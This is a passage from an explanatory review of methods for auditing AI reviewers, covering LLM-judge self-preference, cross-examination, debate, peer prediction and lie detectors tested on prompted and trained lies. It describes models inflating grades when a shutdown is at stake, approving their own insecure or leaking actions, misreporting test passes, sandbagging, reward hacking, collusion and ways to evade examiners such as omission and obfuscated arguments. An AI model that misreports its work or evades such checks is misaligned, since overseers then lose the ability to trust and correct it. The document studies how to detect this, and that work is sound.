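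The effect was strongest for bad work. In the code correctness test, the model rated a working fix above a broken one in about 99 percent of pairs when it saw them in a new conversation. This fell to 92 percent when the fix came from its own previous turn, and to 89 percent when it wrote and rated the fix in a single turn. In another test, the researchers planted comments in the code that led the model to write insecure programs. In one version, a model was five times as likely to approve such a program when the program appeared to be its own work. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 after it appeared to have leaked them itself.

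The researchers gave these models no stake in the outcome. The bias was much weaker when another model or a person had actually written the action. A developer who tests a reviewer on a fixed set of other people's code may therefore overestimate how well it will review its own code.

Merely telling the model that it had written the action had little effect. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in a more subjective task. Ten models each selected 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, and the same models then rated the selections for qualities such as originality and coherence. The ingredients were ready-made sentences, so the graders could not recognise an author by its writing style.

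Without labels, most graders gave their own selections higher scores on average. Kimi K2.6 rated its own 1.09 points higher on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other grader also rated Kimi's selections highly. When the researchers adjusted for how good the selections were and how harshly each grader scored, and left out two graders that gave almost everything similar scores, graders' average preference for their own selections was 0.003 points.

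The researchers then labelled selections as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", regardless of who had made them. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher on average when labelled as the grader's own than when labelled as another model's. All ten graders showed this bias. Six both raised the scores of work labelled as their own and lowered the scores of work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 reliably did only the first, and GPT-5.5 only the second.

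A model that knows it is grading another model may therefore be too harsh. Potter and colleagues found the opposite when a shutdown was at stake. The effect also varies with the task. On research proposals, the label "your own" raised the overall score by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered the score for feasibility. The disagreement with Khullar and colleagues may come from the material, since a label can more easily influence a judgment of originality than one of whether code works. This is only a guess, because the two studies also used different models and wording.

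Models can favour their own answers even when they don't know who wrote them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing which model had written each one. The researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced this preference by about 0.09 places.

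Holding the answer fixed means a model gets no credit for writing better answers. But a model that is wrong about a drug dose may put the wrong dose in its answer and then, for the same reason, mark that answer correct. Its ranking would look like favouritism even if it did not favour the answer for being its own.

Models also favour the output of related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied four older families of models with published weights: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Graders from each family chose between pairs of answers, shown in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. The answers all came from models other than the grader, some of them from its own family.

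It might seem natural to compare how often the Qwen grader supports Qwen answers with how often it supports the rest. This gives Qwen an apparent bias of 16 points and Yi almost none, largely because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse. The researchers instead kept the answers fixed and compared graders:

family preference = support from the same family's grader − average support from the other graders

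Qwen answers received 62.0 percent support from the Qwen grader and 54.4 percent from the other graders, a preference of 7.6 points. Yi's preference was also 7.6 points, but it did not show up in the simpler comparison. Across the four families, the preference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points and was 6.7 overall.

Much of this preference may come from familiarity. A grader can compute a probability for each word of an answer, and these probabilities were higher for answers from its own family. When the researchers controlled for this, their estimate of the family effect fell by 61 percent. They do not claim that familiarity causes the preference, and some of the effect remained. Graders may also make the same errors as the systems they grade, which would produce agreement without favouritism.

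### When favouritism is a weak grader's mistake

The graders in that study were also unreliable for reasons unrelated to model family. In 55.4 percent of cases, a grader chose a different winner when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. Errors this frequent can easily be mistaken for preferences.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of graders' apparent self-preference comes from error. A grader that chooses its own wrong answer to a difficult question over another model's correct one may be favouring itself. It may also be unable to tell which answer is right, since it has already got the question wrong.

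The researchers therefore replaced the grader's wrong answer with a wrong answer from a third model and asked again. In this control, there was no answer of its own to prefer. They counted as self-preference only the extra probability that the grader gave to its own wrong answer, compared with the substitutes. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, two graders gave quite different results:

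| Grader | Probability of choosing its own wrong answer | Excess over other models' wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0% | 19.3 points |

Llama chose wrong answers about as readily whether or not it had written them, while Qwen favoured its own. Over 37,448 pairs, 10.4 percent of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control. The models were mostly older than those in the medical study, and the excess was spread very unevenly, so the figure can't be applied to a particular grader in use today. But a developer who sees a grader choose its own wrong answers should check how it treats wrong answers it didn't write before calling it biased.

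### Changing only the stakes or the label

An auditor can combine these methods to separate motive, bias and error. Each method changes one thing while keeping the outputs and the marking criteria the same.

| What the auditor changes | What a consistent shift in the grade shows | Other explanations to check |
|---|---|---|
| the consequence of a low grade | the stakes affect the grade | the new prompt also changes the pass mark or the amount of care |
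| the stated author | the label affects the grade | a real model name carries a reputation |
| the place of the output, in the user's message or the grader's own turn | apparent authorship affects the grade | the rest of the conversation affects it |
| the grader | the graders differ | one of them is less able, or finds the text more familiar |

In an invented example, a reviewer model marks 20 answers by another model. It passes 11 when told in the prompt that the marks will go into an archive, but 15 of the same 20 when told that the company will shut down the other model if fewer than 15 pass.

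One run of each version would not mean much, because the reviewer may mark differently each time. Suppose the auditor runs each version 30 times in fresh conversations, and the number of passes stays between 10 and 12 in the archive version and between 14 and 16 in the shutdown version. Chance would then not plausibly explain the difference of four passes. A fixed weakness, such as a preference for long answers or a misunderstanding of the criteria, could not explain it either, because it would affect both versions.

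The shutdown prompt also contains the number 15, which the archive prompt does not, and the reviewer may have moved its count towards that number. To check this, the auditor can keep the pass mark but make the consequence trivial, such as a new logo for the product. If the count returns to 11, the prospect of shutdown changed the grade, not the number alone. The auditor can also test whether the reviewer is especially sympathetic to AIs by telling it that a person wrote the answers and would lose their job.

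This doesn't establish which count is right, but an auditor who knows the correct answers beforehand can tell. If 11 of the 20 are correct, the threat of shutdown made the reviewer too generous. If 15 are correct, the threat made the reviewer more accurate, and it was careless when nothing depended on its marks.

Suppose that 11 answers are correct. The reviewer's grade was then false, and the stakes helped to produce it, but the reviewer may or may not have believed it. It may have recognised nine wrong answers and passed four of them anyway, which would be a lie. Or the threat may have led it to look for ways doubtful answers could be right, and to believe that 15 deserved to pass. A human examiner who rereads a borderline paper before failing a student can make the same mistake in good faith.

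The auditor can learn something from which answers changed from fail to pass. Four loosely worded explanations could well look better on a sympathetic reading, but that is less likely to explain why the reviewer passed a simple sum that it marked wrong in all 30 archive runs. Even then, the auditor would need evidence of whether the reviewer believed the sum was correct when it passed it.

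## Cross-examining one model with another

If the reviewer passed a sum that it had marked wrong thirty times, the auditor could ask it for the correct total, then for the line where the working goes wrong, and check whether the answers fit its decision to pass the sum. This is *cross-examination*, questioning in which the answers can contradict the original claim or one another. It doesn't require a record, so an auditor can use it when logs are missing or altered. Because it takes many questions, researchers usually have a second model ask them.

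### LM vs LM

Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, had one language model, the examiner, question another, the reporter, about a factual claim. The examiner writes a first set of questions, the reporter answers them, and the examiner can then ask follow-up questions for at most five rounds. The examiner must then declare the claim correct or incorrect. In one example, the reporter claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asks who the Greek god of marriage is, the reporter answers Hymenaeus and describes Hera as a goddess of marriage and the wife of Zeus. The examiner asks for more about Hymenaeus and then rejects the claim.

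The claims were the models' answers to questions from the public collections LAMA, PopQA, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. LAMA and PopQA turn simple facts into questions or gaps to fill, and Natural Questions consists of real users' queries. The researchers used reference answers, which the examiner didn't have, to compute the examiner's *precision*, the share of rejected claims that were false, and its *recall*, the share of false claims that it rejected.

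They compared cross-examination with simpler methods, such as asking the reporter whether it was sure or rejecting any answer that the reporter had assigned a low probability. The table gives precision and recall, in percent, with GPT-3 in both roles.

| Method | LAMA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 75 / 18 | 80 / 20 | 75 / 21 | 75 / 23 |
| low probability | 39 / 86 | 40 / 84 | 56 / 73 | 61 / 70 |
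| one cross-examination | 79 / 70 | 82 / 65 | 71 / 67 | 76 / 69 |
| majority of three cross-examinations | 81 / 78 | 83 / 72 | 79 / 77 | 82 / 71 |

GPT-3 rarely expressed doubt when asked directly, so that method missed about four in five false claims. The probability method caught more false claims, but on the first two collections most of the claims it rejected were true.

ChatGPT did about as well when it examined LLaMA-7B, a much weaker model, with precision of 80 to 88 percent and recall of 74 to 77 percent over three examinations. Some of that success may come from ChatGPT's own knowledge. The researchers did not rule this out, because they did not test how well ChatGPT judged LLaMA's claims without questioning LLaMA.

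It's also unclear how much the follow-up questions contributed. Cohen and colleagues report a large drop without them. On Natural Questions, for example, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 78 to 68. But the 78 comes from three examinations. A single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5, so if the version without them was also a single examination, the follow-ups added almost nothing on that dataset.

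### Reporters that have a reason to deceive

These experiments tested for errors rather than lies, since the reporters had no reason to defend a wrong answer and probably believed most of what they said. Cohen and colleagues also prompted GPT-3 and ChatGPT to make up false answers, and three examinations rejected between 76 and 99 percent of them, depending on the model and the collection. But the standard procedure only tells the reporter to answer questions about its claim, so it was free to contradict its false answer, whereas a liar would try to stay consistent.

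More recently, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Chinese models whose training leads them to state falsehoods about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. They asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions, ten times each. The models often stated falsehoods but sometimes answered the same kind of question truthfully, so repeating a question can produce a contradiction. The majority answer is not a reliable guide to the truth, since the false version may be more common. The researchers favored questions that got mixed answers over ones the models always refuse, so contradictions are probably less common on censored topics in general than in this set.

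In other experiments, called *consultancy*, researchers assign a model an answer to argue for, which is wrong half the time, and a judge questions the model to try to work out the truth. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as the consultant and little-known technologies as the subject. Human judges were right 51 percent of the time before questioning the consultant and 49 percent afterwards.

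*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the human judges' errors in an earlier consultancy experiment to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. A consultant can do that without contradicting itself. Still, these results may be too pessimistic for an auditor with specific questions, because it is easier to stay vague when arguing a case about an unfamiliar technology than when claiming that 18 of 20 tests passed.

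### Three premises

The argument for cross-examination comes from the courtroom. It assumes that the teller of a false story cannot keep all its consequences consistent, that the examiner can find the inconsistencies, and that the examiner will report honestly what it finds. All three assumptions are doubtful for language models, though to different degrees.

**A false story is hard to keep consistent.** In one of Cohen and colleagues' examinations, the reporter claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices (it has six). Under questioning, it repeated the number and added that three edges meet at each vertex, which describes a cube. The two answers are consistent with each other and even imply the right number of edges for an octahedron, since 8 × 3 / 2 = 12. The contradiction appears only if the examiner also asks about faces. An octahedron has eight, so vertices − edges + faces would be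 8 − 12 + 8 = 4, but Euler's formula requires 2.

This reporter was presumably just mistaken. Cohen and colleagues found wrong intermediate answers in about 80 percent of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, and they suggest that models may contain sets of false facts that are consistent with one another.

A deliberate liar is harder to catch if it changes as little as possible. A reviewer that saw 14 of 20 tests pass and reported 18 has to lie about only four results. It can still name every test, give the right date and describe the code accurately. It also doesn't have to remember its story, because a model can reread everything it has said in the conversation. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog test whether a model will stick to its story by asking "Are you sure?" after it contradicts a belief it stated earlier. Smith and colleagues note a common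 argument that a sufficiently capable schemer would be extremely difficult to tell from an honest model by its behaviour. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* points out that a reporter that deceives by omission may never make a clearly false claim for an examiner to contradict.

A model can also contradict itself when its original claim is true. Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) and Georgia Tech asked chatbots over 40,000 questions about popular films and novels. The chatbots had to produce true and false statements, verify them, and respond again after a user nudged them. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* reports that none was fully self-consistent, and that some gave way badly when nudged. In WXXI News' *RIT researchers find that AI chatbots have a truth problem* (2026), KhudaBukhsh, one of the researchers, suggested that the chatbots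 may be trying to please the user. An examiner's leading questions can therefore cause the contradiction it then reports. In Cohen and colleagues' examinations, the reporter gave a false answer during questioning in about 45 percent of the cases where a true claim was wrongly rejected.

If a model is honest but muddled, inconsistency in its answers is better evidence of uncertainty than of deceit. Scientific American describes a method in which a second model compares several answers from the first and uses their consistency to estimate how uncertain the first model is.

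**The examiner can find the inconsistency.** In the octahedron case, the examiner needed to know Euler's formula, or at least to ask about faces. Cohen and colleagues found that ChatGPT broke claims down into smaller questions in about 75 percent of examinations, compared with about 10 percent for GPT-3. They think this may explain why ChatGPT was the better examiner.

*Cross-Examiner* (2025), which tests the consistency of models' explanations, got its best follow-up questions by combining a language model with hand-built rules. At least two annotators gave the top mark to over 55 percent of these questions, compared with less than half of the questions from the best method that used only a language model. Asking for more questions lowered their quality.

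An examiner weaker than the reporter may also be persuaded by it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes consultancy experiments in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, and were less accurate as a result. In preliminary runs reported in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), letting the judge ask questions made no significant difference to its accuracy, even though the model it questioned had not been told to defend an answer it thought was wrong. If a weak examiner reports no contradictions, the auditor therefore learns very little about a strong reporter.

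**Cross-examination assumes that the examiner reports honestly.** An examiner's verdict is itself one model's report on another, so it can go wrong in all the ways a reviewer's report can. For instance, the examiner may be lenient toward a model from its own family. A rejection is fairly easy to check, because the examiner can quote the two conflicting answers and a person can look them up in the transcript. An all-clear is harder to check, because the examiner may have asked only questions that the reporter could answer comfortably.

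Rewarding the examiner for catching mistakes creates the opposite problem. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions in front of a weaker judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic came to write much longer texts and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers. An honest but muddled reporter would do badly against an examiner like this.

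### Questioning witnesses separately

Within a conversation, a reporter can make each answer consistent with the earlier ones. Investigators deal with this by questioning witnesses separately, and computer scientists have worked out exactly how much that can achieve.

In an *interactive proof*, a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover that may have unlimited power and may be lying. In a *multi-prover interactive proof*, an idea from the late 1980s, the verifier questions two provers that can agree on a strategy beforehand but cannot communicate once the questions start.

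Suppose a single prover falsely claims that three colours are enough to colour a map of 20 countries and 50 borders so that no two neighbouring countries match. If the verifier picks one border and asks for the colours on both sides, the prover can always name two different colours. To catch the prover, the verifier would have to keep asking about the same map and remember the answers until the prover had no valid colour left to give, which is impossible if the map is too big to go through.

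With two provers, the verifier asks each about only one country. Half the time, it picks a random border and asks each prover about a different one of the two countries that share it, and the colours must differ. The other half, it asks both about the same randomly chosen country, and the colours must match. Neither prover knows which check is in progress, so its answer can depend only on the country it is asked about, as if it were reading from a colouring it chose in advance.

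If the two colourings differ for some country, the same-country check catches the provers with probability at least 1/2 × 1/20. If the colourings are identical, at least one border has the same colour on both sides, and the border check catches the provers with probability at least 1/2 × 1/50. The provers therefore have at least a 1 percent chance of failing each round, and their chance of surviving 500 rounds is at most 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent.

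The general theorems rely on encoding the claim so that an error shows up in many places and a few questions are enough to detect it. With one prover, an efficient verifier can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. With two provers, it can check the answer to any problem in NEXP, an almost certainly larger class that includes problems whose solutions are far too long for the verifier to read.

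Language models are easy to question separately. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) notes that an examiner can run several copies of a model, or query one model with the earlier messages removed. The reviewer that saw 14 passes and reported 18 has to present four of the six failed tests as passes to support its number. There are 15 ways to choose four tests out of six, so two separate copies choosing at random would hide the same four only once in 15 times. Asking both copies which two tests failed would usually expose them.

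Questioning two copies of a model separately prevents each from adapting its story to the conversation, but the copies share the same habits. If both hide the first four failures in the log, their answers will match every time. A theorem on what observers can distinguish gives the exact condition under which a second observer adds anything. Using two different models might help, provided that they don't make up the same things.

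### When two models invent the same answer

Suppose an auditor separately asks two models about five details of an event that never happened, and each detail has four equally likely answers. If the models fabricate independently, they agree on any one detail a quarter of the time, and on all five with probability

(1/4)^5 = 1/1,024

or about once in 1,000 times. If instead they agree on a fabrication 80 percent of the time per question, the probability is

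0.8^5 ≈ 0.33

or about a third of the time. Two honest and competent witnesses would agree on nearly everything. Full agreement is therefore about 1,000 times as likely from honest witnesses as from independent fabricators, but only about three times as likely as from the second pair. It would take 31 questions to get the second pair's chance of full agreement below one in 1,000, and even this assumes that their agreement on one question has no bearing on the next.

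Today's models appear closer to the second pair, at least on multiple-choice tests. On questions about Colombian law, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent.

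*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors, which is a reason to doubt that better models will be better checks on each other. The overlap is also hard to predict from public information. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

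The evidence on recent models from different developers is thinner. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four got six of them wrong, and GPT-4.1 and the Claude models were highly confident in the wrong answers they shared. But the sample was small, and at least one comparison was not statistically significant.

A second model can still be useful despite these figures. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, two models both get 10 wrong and exactly one of them gets another 30 wrong. If they choose the same wrong answer on 8 of the first 10, they share 80 percent of their joint errors. But *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that divides the shared wrong answers by the number of questions that at least one model got wrong, which here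 gives 8/40, or 20 percent. On the other 32 questions the models disagree, so the auditor knows to look further.

Multiple-choice tests also include plausible wrong answers, which may lead different models to choose the same one. An auditor can probably learn more from open questions about details that have many plausible values. For example, two models that are making up their answers should be more likely to disagree when asked for the exact text of an error message than when asked whether there was one.

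### Debate

Instead of questioning the reporter, an auditor can have another model argue against it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training models on a game in which two of them take turns making short statements and a person judges which gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that a debater who knows where the other's argument fails will point this out, so the judge doesn't have to check everything. In the idealised mathematical version, with perfect play on both sides, an efficient judge can settle any problem in PSPACE.

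Debaters can get round this by using a term in two senses. Suppose a debater defends the claim that 18 tests passed by saying that 10 passed in the login group and 8 in the payments group. Four of the passing tests belong to both groups, so only 14 passed. If the opponent challenges the payments figure, the debater says that it includes the shared tests, so 8 is correct. If the opponent challenges the addition, the debater says that the shared tests count only towards login, so there is no overlap.

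Cross-examination prevents this evasion. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a rule that lets a debater erase the opponent's memory of the current debate, ask it whether a statement is true, and bring the answer back into the debate. Without that memory, the opponent has to say whether the payments group includes the shared tests without knowing which challenge is coming. If the group includes them, the addition is wrong, and if not, only 4 tests in the group passed. In theory, this rule extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the same gain as adding a second prover.

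*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses a related game in which the cross-examiner either accepts each step of a long calculation or stops and disputes it. The verifier settles only the disputed step. This works if the cross-examiner can tell which step is wrong. A dishonest debater may present an argument with so many parts that neither side knows where the error is, leaving the cross-examiner to guess. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem and have not solved it in general.

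The experiments so far test simpler forms of debate, without the memory-erasing rule. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41 to 58 percent on the same topics where consultancy had made no difference. When models were the judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that was not quite significant.

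Elasky and colleagues had one model solve programming problems and visual logic puzzles, a second model agree or disagree with the solution, and a third, weaker model judge it. They scored judges on the average of how well they identified right solutions and how well they identified wrong ones. Judges who heard both models scored 7 to 16 points higher than judges who heard only the solver in three of the five combinations of models, but did no better in the other two. Most of the gain came from judges rejecting wrong solutions they would otherwise have accepted.

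Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two combinations where debate failed, judges checked less themselves when they had a critic. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so an auditor could save money by asking for a single independent critique. The conditions for success are a well-supported guess, since they are based on only five combinations.

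Debate may be more useful in training. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model only to persuade the weaker judge, it learned to convince the judge of wrong solutions, and its accuracy fell after an early peak. With a critic limited to 150 words, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy rose only from 72.6 to 74.7 percent, compared with 77.3 percent for a model trained with the correct answers. But someone without an answer key cannot see when accuracy has peaked, so avoiding the later decline matters more than the two-point gain.

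### Peer prediction

In debate, somebody still has to judge the arguments. *Peer prediction* replaces the judge's opinion with a prediction. Several models, the *participants*, answer the same question separately, and another model, the *expert*, estimates how likely each answer is. A participant earns points if seeing its answer helps the expert predict what the others said:

score = log P(other's answer, given this answer) − log P(other's answer)

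Suppose the expert initially gives participant B's answer a probability of 25 percent. If participant A's answer raises this to 75 percent, A scores log 3, or about 1.1 with natural logarithms. If A's answer is misleading and lowers it to 5 percent, A scores log 0.2, or about −1.6. Nobody has to know which answer is correct. The idea is that honest, informative answers help predict the other answers because they all depend on the same world.

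*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapted the method to language models. In the basic theorem, all participants and experts share the same assumptions about how answers relate. Honest answering is then an equilibrium, meaning no participant gains by deceiving while the rest are honest. No other equilibrium gives participants a higher reward. If their assumptions differ, a weaker version of the result holds for large and varied groups.

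In one experiment, the researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The participants were four copies of a Llama model, one of them instructed to deceive, and the expert was a model with 135 million parameters. This second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy, and it restored more than training on direct verdicts from a judge about 50 times the expert's size.

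The method detected deceivers better the larger the participants were relative to the expert, with size differences of over 100 times. Models asked to judge answers directly did worse than chance against deceivers 5 to 20 times their size. The method's success is the most encouraging result so far for an examiner weaker than the reporter.

It depends on the other participants, however. The theorems cover a participant that deceives alone, and Qiu and colleagues describe collusion as a challenging problem that needs further research. Even without colluding, models that share a fabrication may help an expert predict one another's answers very well, and the evidence on shared errors makes this a practical worry. The scores are also relative, so an auditor can use them to rank two reviewers by honesty over thousands of questions, but not to check whether 18 tests passed.

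### What a contradiction proves

Cohen and colleagues quote a line from the film *Witness for the Prosecution*: "Were you lying then or are you lying now?" A contradiction doesn't justify either accusation. Suppose the reviewer says that 18 of 20 tests passed and later, when questioned, names six that failed. If both answers describe the same run, then the total, the number of passes or the list of failures must be wrong, but the conflict doesn't show which. The original report may be true and the list wrong, perhaps because the question was leading.

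When separate models disagree, the auditor also doesn't know whose statement is false. If one reviewer reports 18 and another reports 14, either or both could be wrong. The auditor could settle the disagreement by checking the test log, but not by finding a third reviewer that reports 18, since two models can easily share an error.

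## Detecting that a false statement is deliberate

Once the test log shows 14 passes, the auditor knows that the reviewer's report of 18 is false, but not whether the reviewer believed it. Researchers have built lie detectors to judge this from a model's later answers, its chain of thought or its activations. To test a detector, they need statements they already know to be lies, and these are hard to obtain.

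### The belief problem

Researchers can't label a statement as a lie until they know what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is circular, because a method that could establish a model's belief while the model was claiming the opposite would itself be a lie detector. They add that tests can therefore include only lies that some existing method exposes, for example by asking the same question when the model has no reason to lie. Tests leave out all other lies, so their results may overstate how well the detectors work.

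Training a model to state a falsehood may not solve this problem, because the model may come to believe what it says or may only learn a reflex. Smith and colleagues give the example of a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice. They think such a model is probably responding to the name, much as an opossum plays dead when threatened, and isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. The model may know that its answers are wrong, or training may have taught it that the name changes which answer is right.

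Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms from earlier research and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One family had been trained to underperform, and its developers had written that the models probably had no concept of doing so on purpose. If a detector fails on such a model, it could be because the detector is poor or because the model was not lying.

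Prompts can also make it hard to tell whether a false statement is deliberate. Liars' Bench, a public test set for lie detectors, includes a part where researchers tell a model to deceive. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply there counts as a lie if the model gets wrong a statement that it otherwise judges correctly. This assumes that the prompt doesn't change what the model believes, which isn't always true. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in a system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation) that it was Qwen, a different model. It kept claiming to be Qwen unless they gave it convincing evidence or used prompts close to a jailbreak. When the assigned role was more obviously fictional, telling the model "You can stop roleplaying now" almost always made it return to its old identity. They conclude that the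 Qwen prompt probably changed what the model believed about itself, so its claim to be Qwen was honest.

The answer key can also be wrong. Another part of Liars' Bench uses multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects, and counts a model as lying if it answers correctly when the question is phrased neutrally but wrongly when a correct answer would help someone cause harm. Cooney and colleagues had a model without the usual refusals check the questions. After spot checks by hand, they suspect that about a third have faulty or ambiguous answers. Among Llama 3.3 70B's responses, their checker disputed the official answer for 34 percent of the supposed lies and 13 percent of the honest replies.

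A statement correctly labelled as deliberately false may still not be deceptive. In an earlier version of the same test, Gemma 3 27B often picked a wrong letter and then told the user that it had done so deliberately, to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues read this as a compromise between refusing and obeying the instruction to reply with one letter.

### Four detectors

Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) developed the oldest of the four detectors that Cooney and colleagues compared. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, they guessed that a model that has just lied will answer later questions differently. After a suspect statement, they ask the model 48 fixed yes-or-no questions unrelated to the statement. Some concern lying ("Does it sometimes feel good to lie?"), some are factual ("Is Venezuela located in Asia?"), and some have no right answer, such as whether swift idea quakes are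 green. They ask each question in a fresh copy of the conversation so that the answers can't influence one another. A simple classifier then estimates the probability that the statement was a lie from the 48 answers.

The classifier was trained on GPT-3.5, which was prompted either to lie or to be honest. Its *AUROC* is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest statement. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the ranking is backwards. On new questions, the classifier's AUROC was close to 1. It fell to 0.76 in scenarios that gave the model a reason to lie without telling it to, such as selling a phone with a short battery life. When the model agreed with a user's wrong suggestion, the AUROC was 0.42.

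The score closely tracked how likely the model was to lie in its next answers. The detector therefore raised false alarms on models that had been told to lie but hadn't yet done so, and missed earlier lies by models that had since been told to be truthful. It might well miss a reviewer that inflated one number but was otherwise honest.

The chain-of-thought judge works more directly. Cooney and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 Pro the whole transcript, including the reasoning, except for the system prompt, which might have contained the instruction to lie. The judge rated its confidence that the model had lied from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counted as a detection. An auditor who uses this method has to trust the judge, as they would any examiner.

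Another detector, the Apollo probe, is applied to the statement itself. To train it, researchers place the same factual sentence after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to deceive, cut the sentence off before its last few words, and record the model's activations. The probe learns to tell the two sets of activations apart. It then scores each token of a new answer and averages the scores.

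Cooney and colleagues introduce a probe on the answer to "did you lie?" They instruct a model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. They ask it which country a famous city is in, then ask whether it lied, and train the probe on the activations at the word "yes" or "no". Because honest models and persistent liars both answer "no", the probe has to rely on some other difference in the activations to tell them apart. They discard cases where an honest model confesses to a lie it didn't tell.

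These detectors need different kinds of access:

| Detector | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| unrelated questions, text answers | the answers, and a way to return to the same point in the conversation |
| unrelated questions, probabilities | the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" |
| chain-of-thought judge | the full reasoning text |
| either probe | the model's activations |

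Only the first version of the unrelated-questions detector works with an ordinary chat service. Cooney and colleagues used the version that uses probabilities, which can detect a shift too small to change a "yes" to a "no".

A detector also needs a threshold to turn scores into verdicts. For every detector except the judge, Cooney and colleagues chose the threshold that flags 1 percent of a model's answers to ordinary instructions. Small mistakes in setting the threshold can greatly change a detector's measured performance. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who introduced the Apollo probe in 2025, reported that it caught at least 96 percent of lies on a role-play dataset with 1 percent false alarms. Their paper described a threshold exceeded by 1 percent of ordinary answers, with each answer scored by the average over its tokens. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code instead used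 a threshold exceeded by 1 percent of individual tokens, pooled over all the ordinary answers. When the threshold was set as the paper described, the probe caught 73.2 percent of lies.

### Prompted lies and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues tested the detectors on prompted lies from 31 models with published weights, ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They asked the models trivia questions under 64 system prompts that encouraged lying, through pressure, role-play or plain instruction, and 64 that encouraged honesty. Half the lying prompts also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71, which is the opposite of what one would expect if lies became harder to detect as models improved. However, the models had been prompted to lie, so the result may not hold for lies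 they tell unprompted.

The judge's balanced accuracy was above 0.9 on most of the models. It was only 0.52 to 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, presumably because these models don't write out their reasoning before they answer.

To study lies that come from training, the researchers built 13 model organisms from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Between them, the organisms have seven hidden behaviours, which they deny when asked. One invents academic citations when answering questions about AI safety, and another underperforms on mathematics in English. Two treat the user as a woman or as a man while denying that they know the user's gender.

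The researchers checked the organisms' beliefs by discarding every response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief, and by giving some of the organisms tasks that depend on the belief without asking about it. For example, an organism that believes the user is a woman should choose feminine endings when it translates "I went to the bakery" into French. The gender organisms acted on the intended belief in 60 percent of such tasks with the older Qwen model and 78 percent with the newer one. Even a firm belief needn't produce a rate of 100 percent, because some tasks can be answered well without it. By comparison, an earlier organism trained to treat the user as a woman assumed a man 23 percent of the time.

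Apart from the judge, every detector did much worse on the organisms than on prompted lies. The table gives medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
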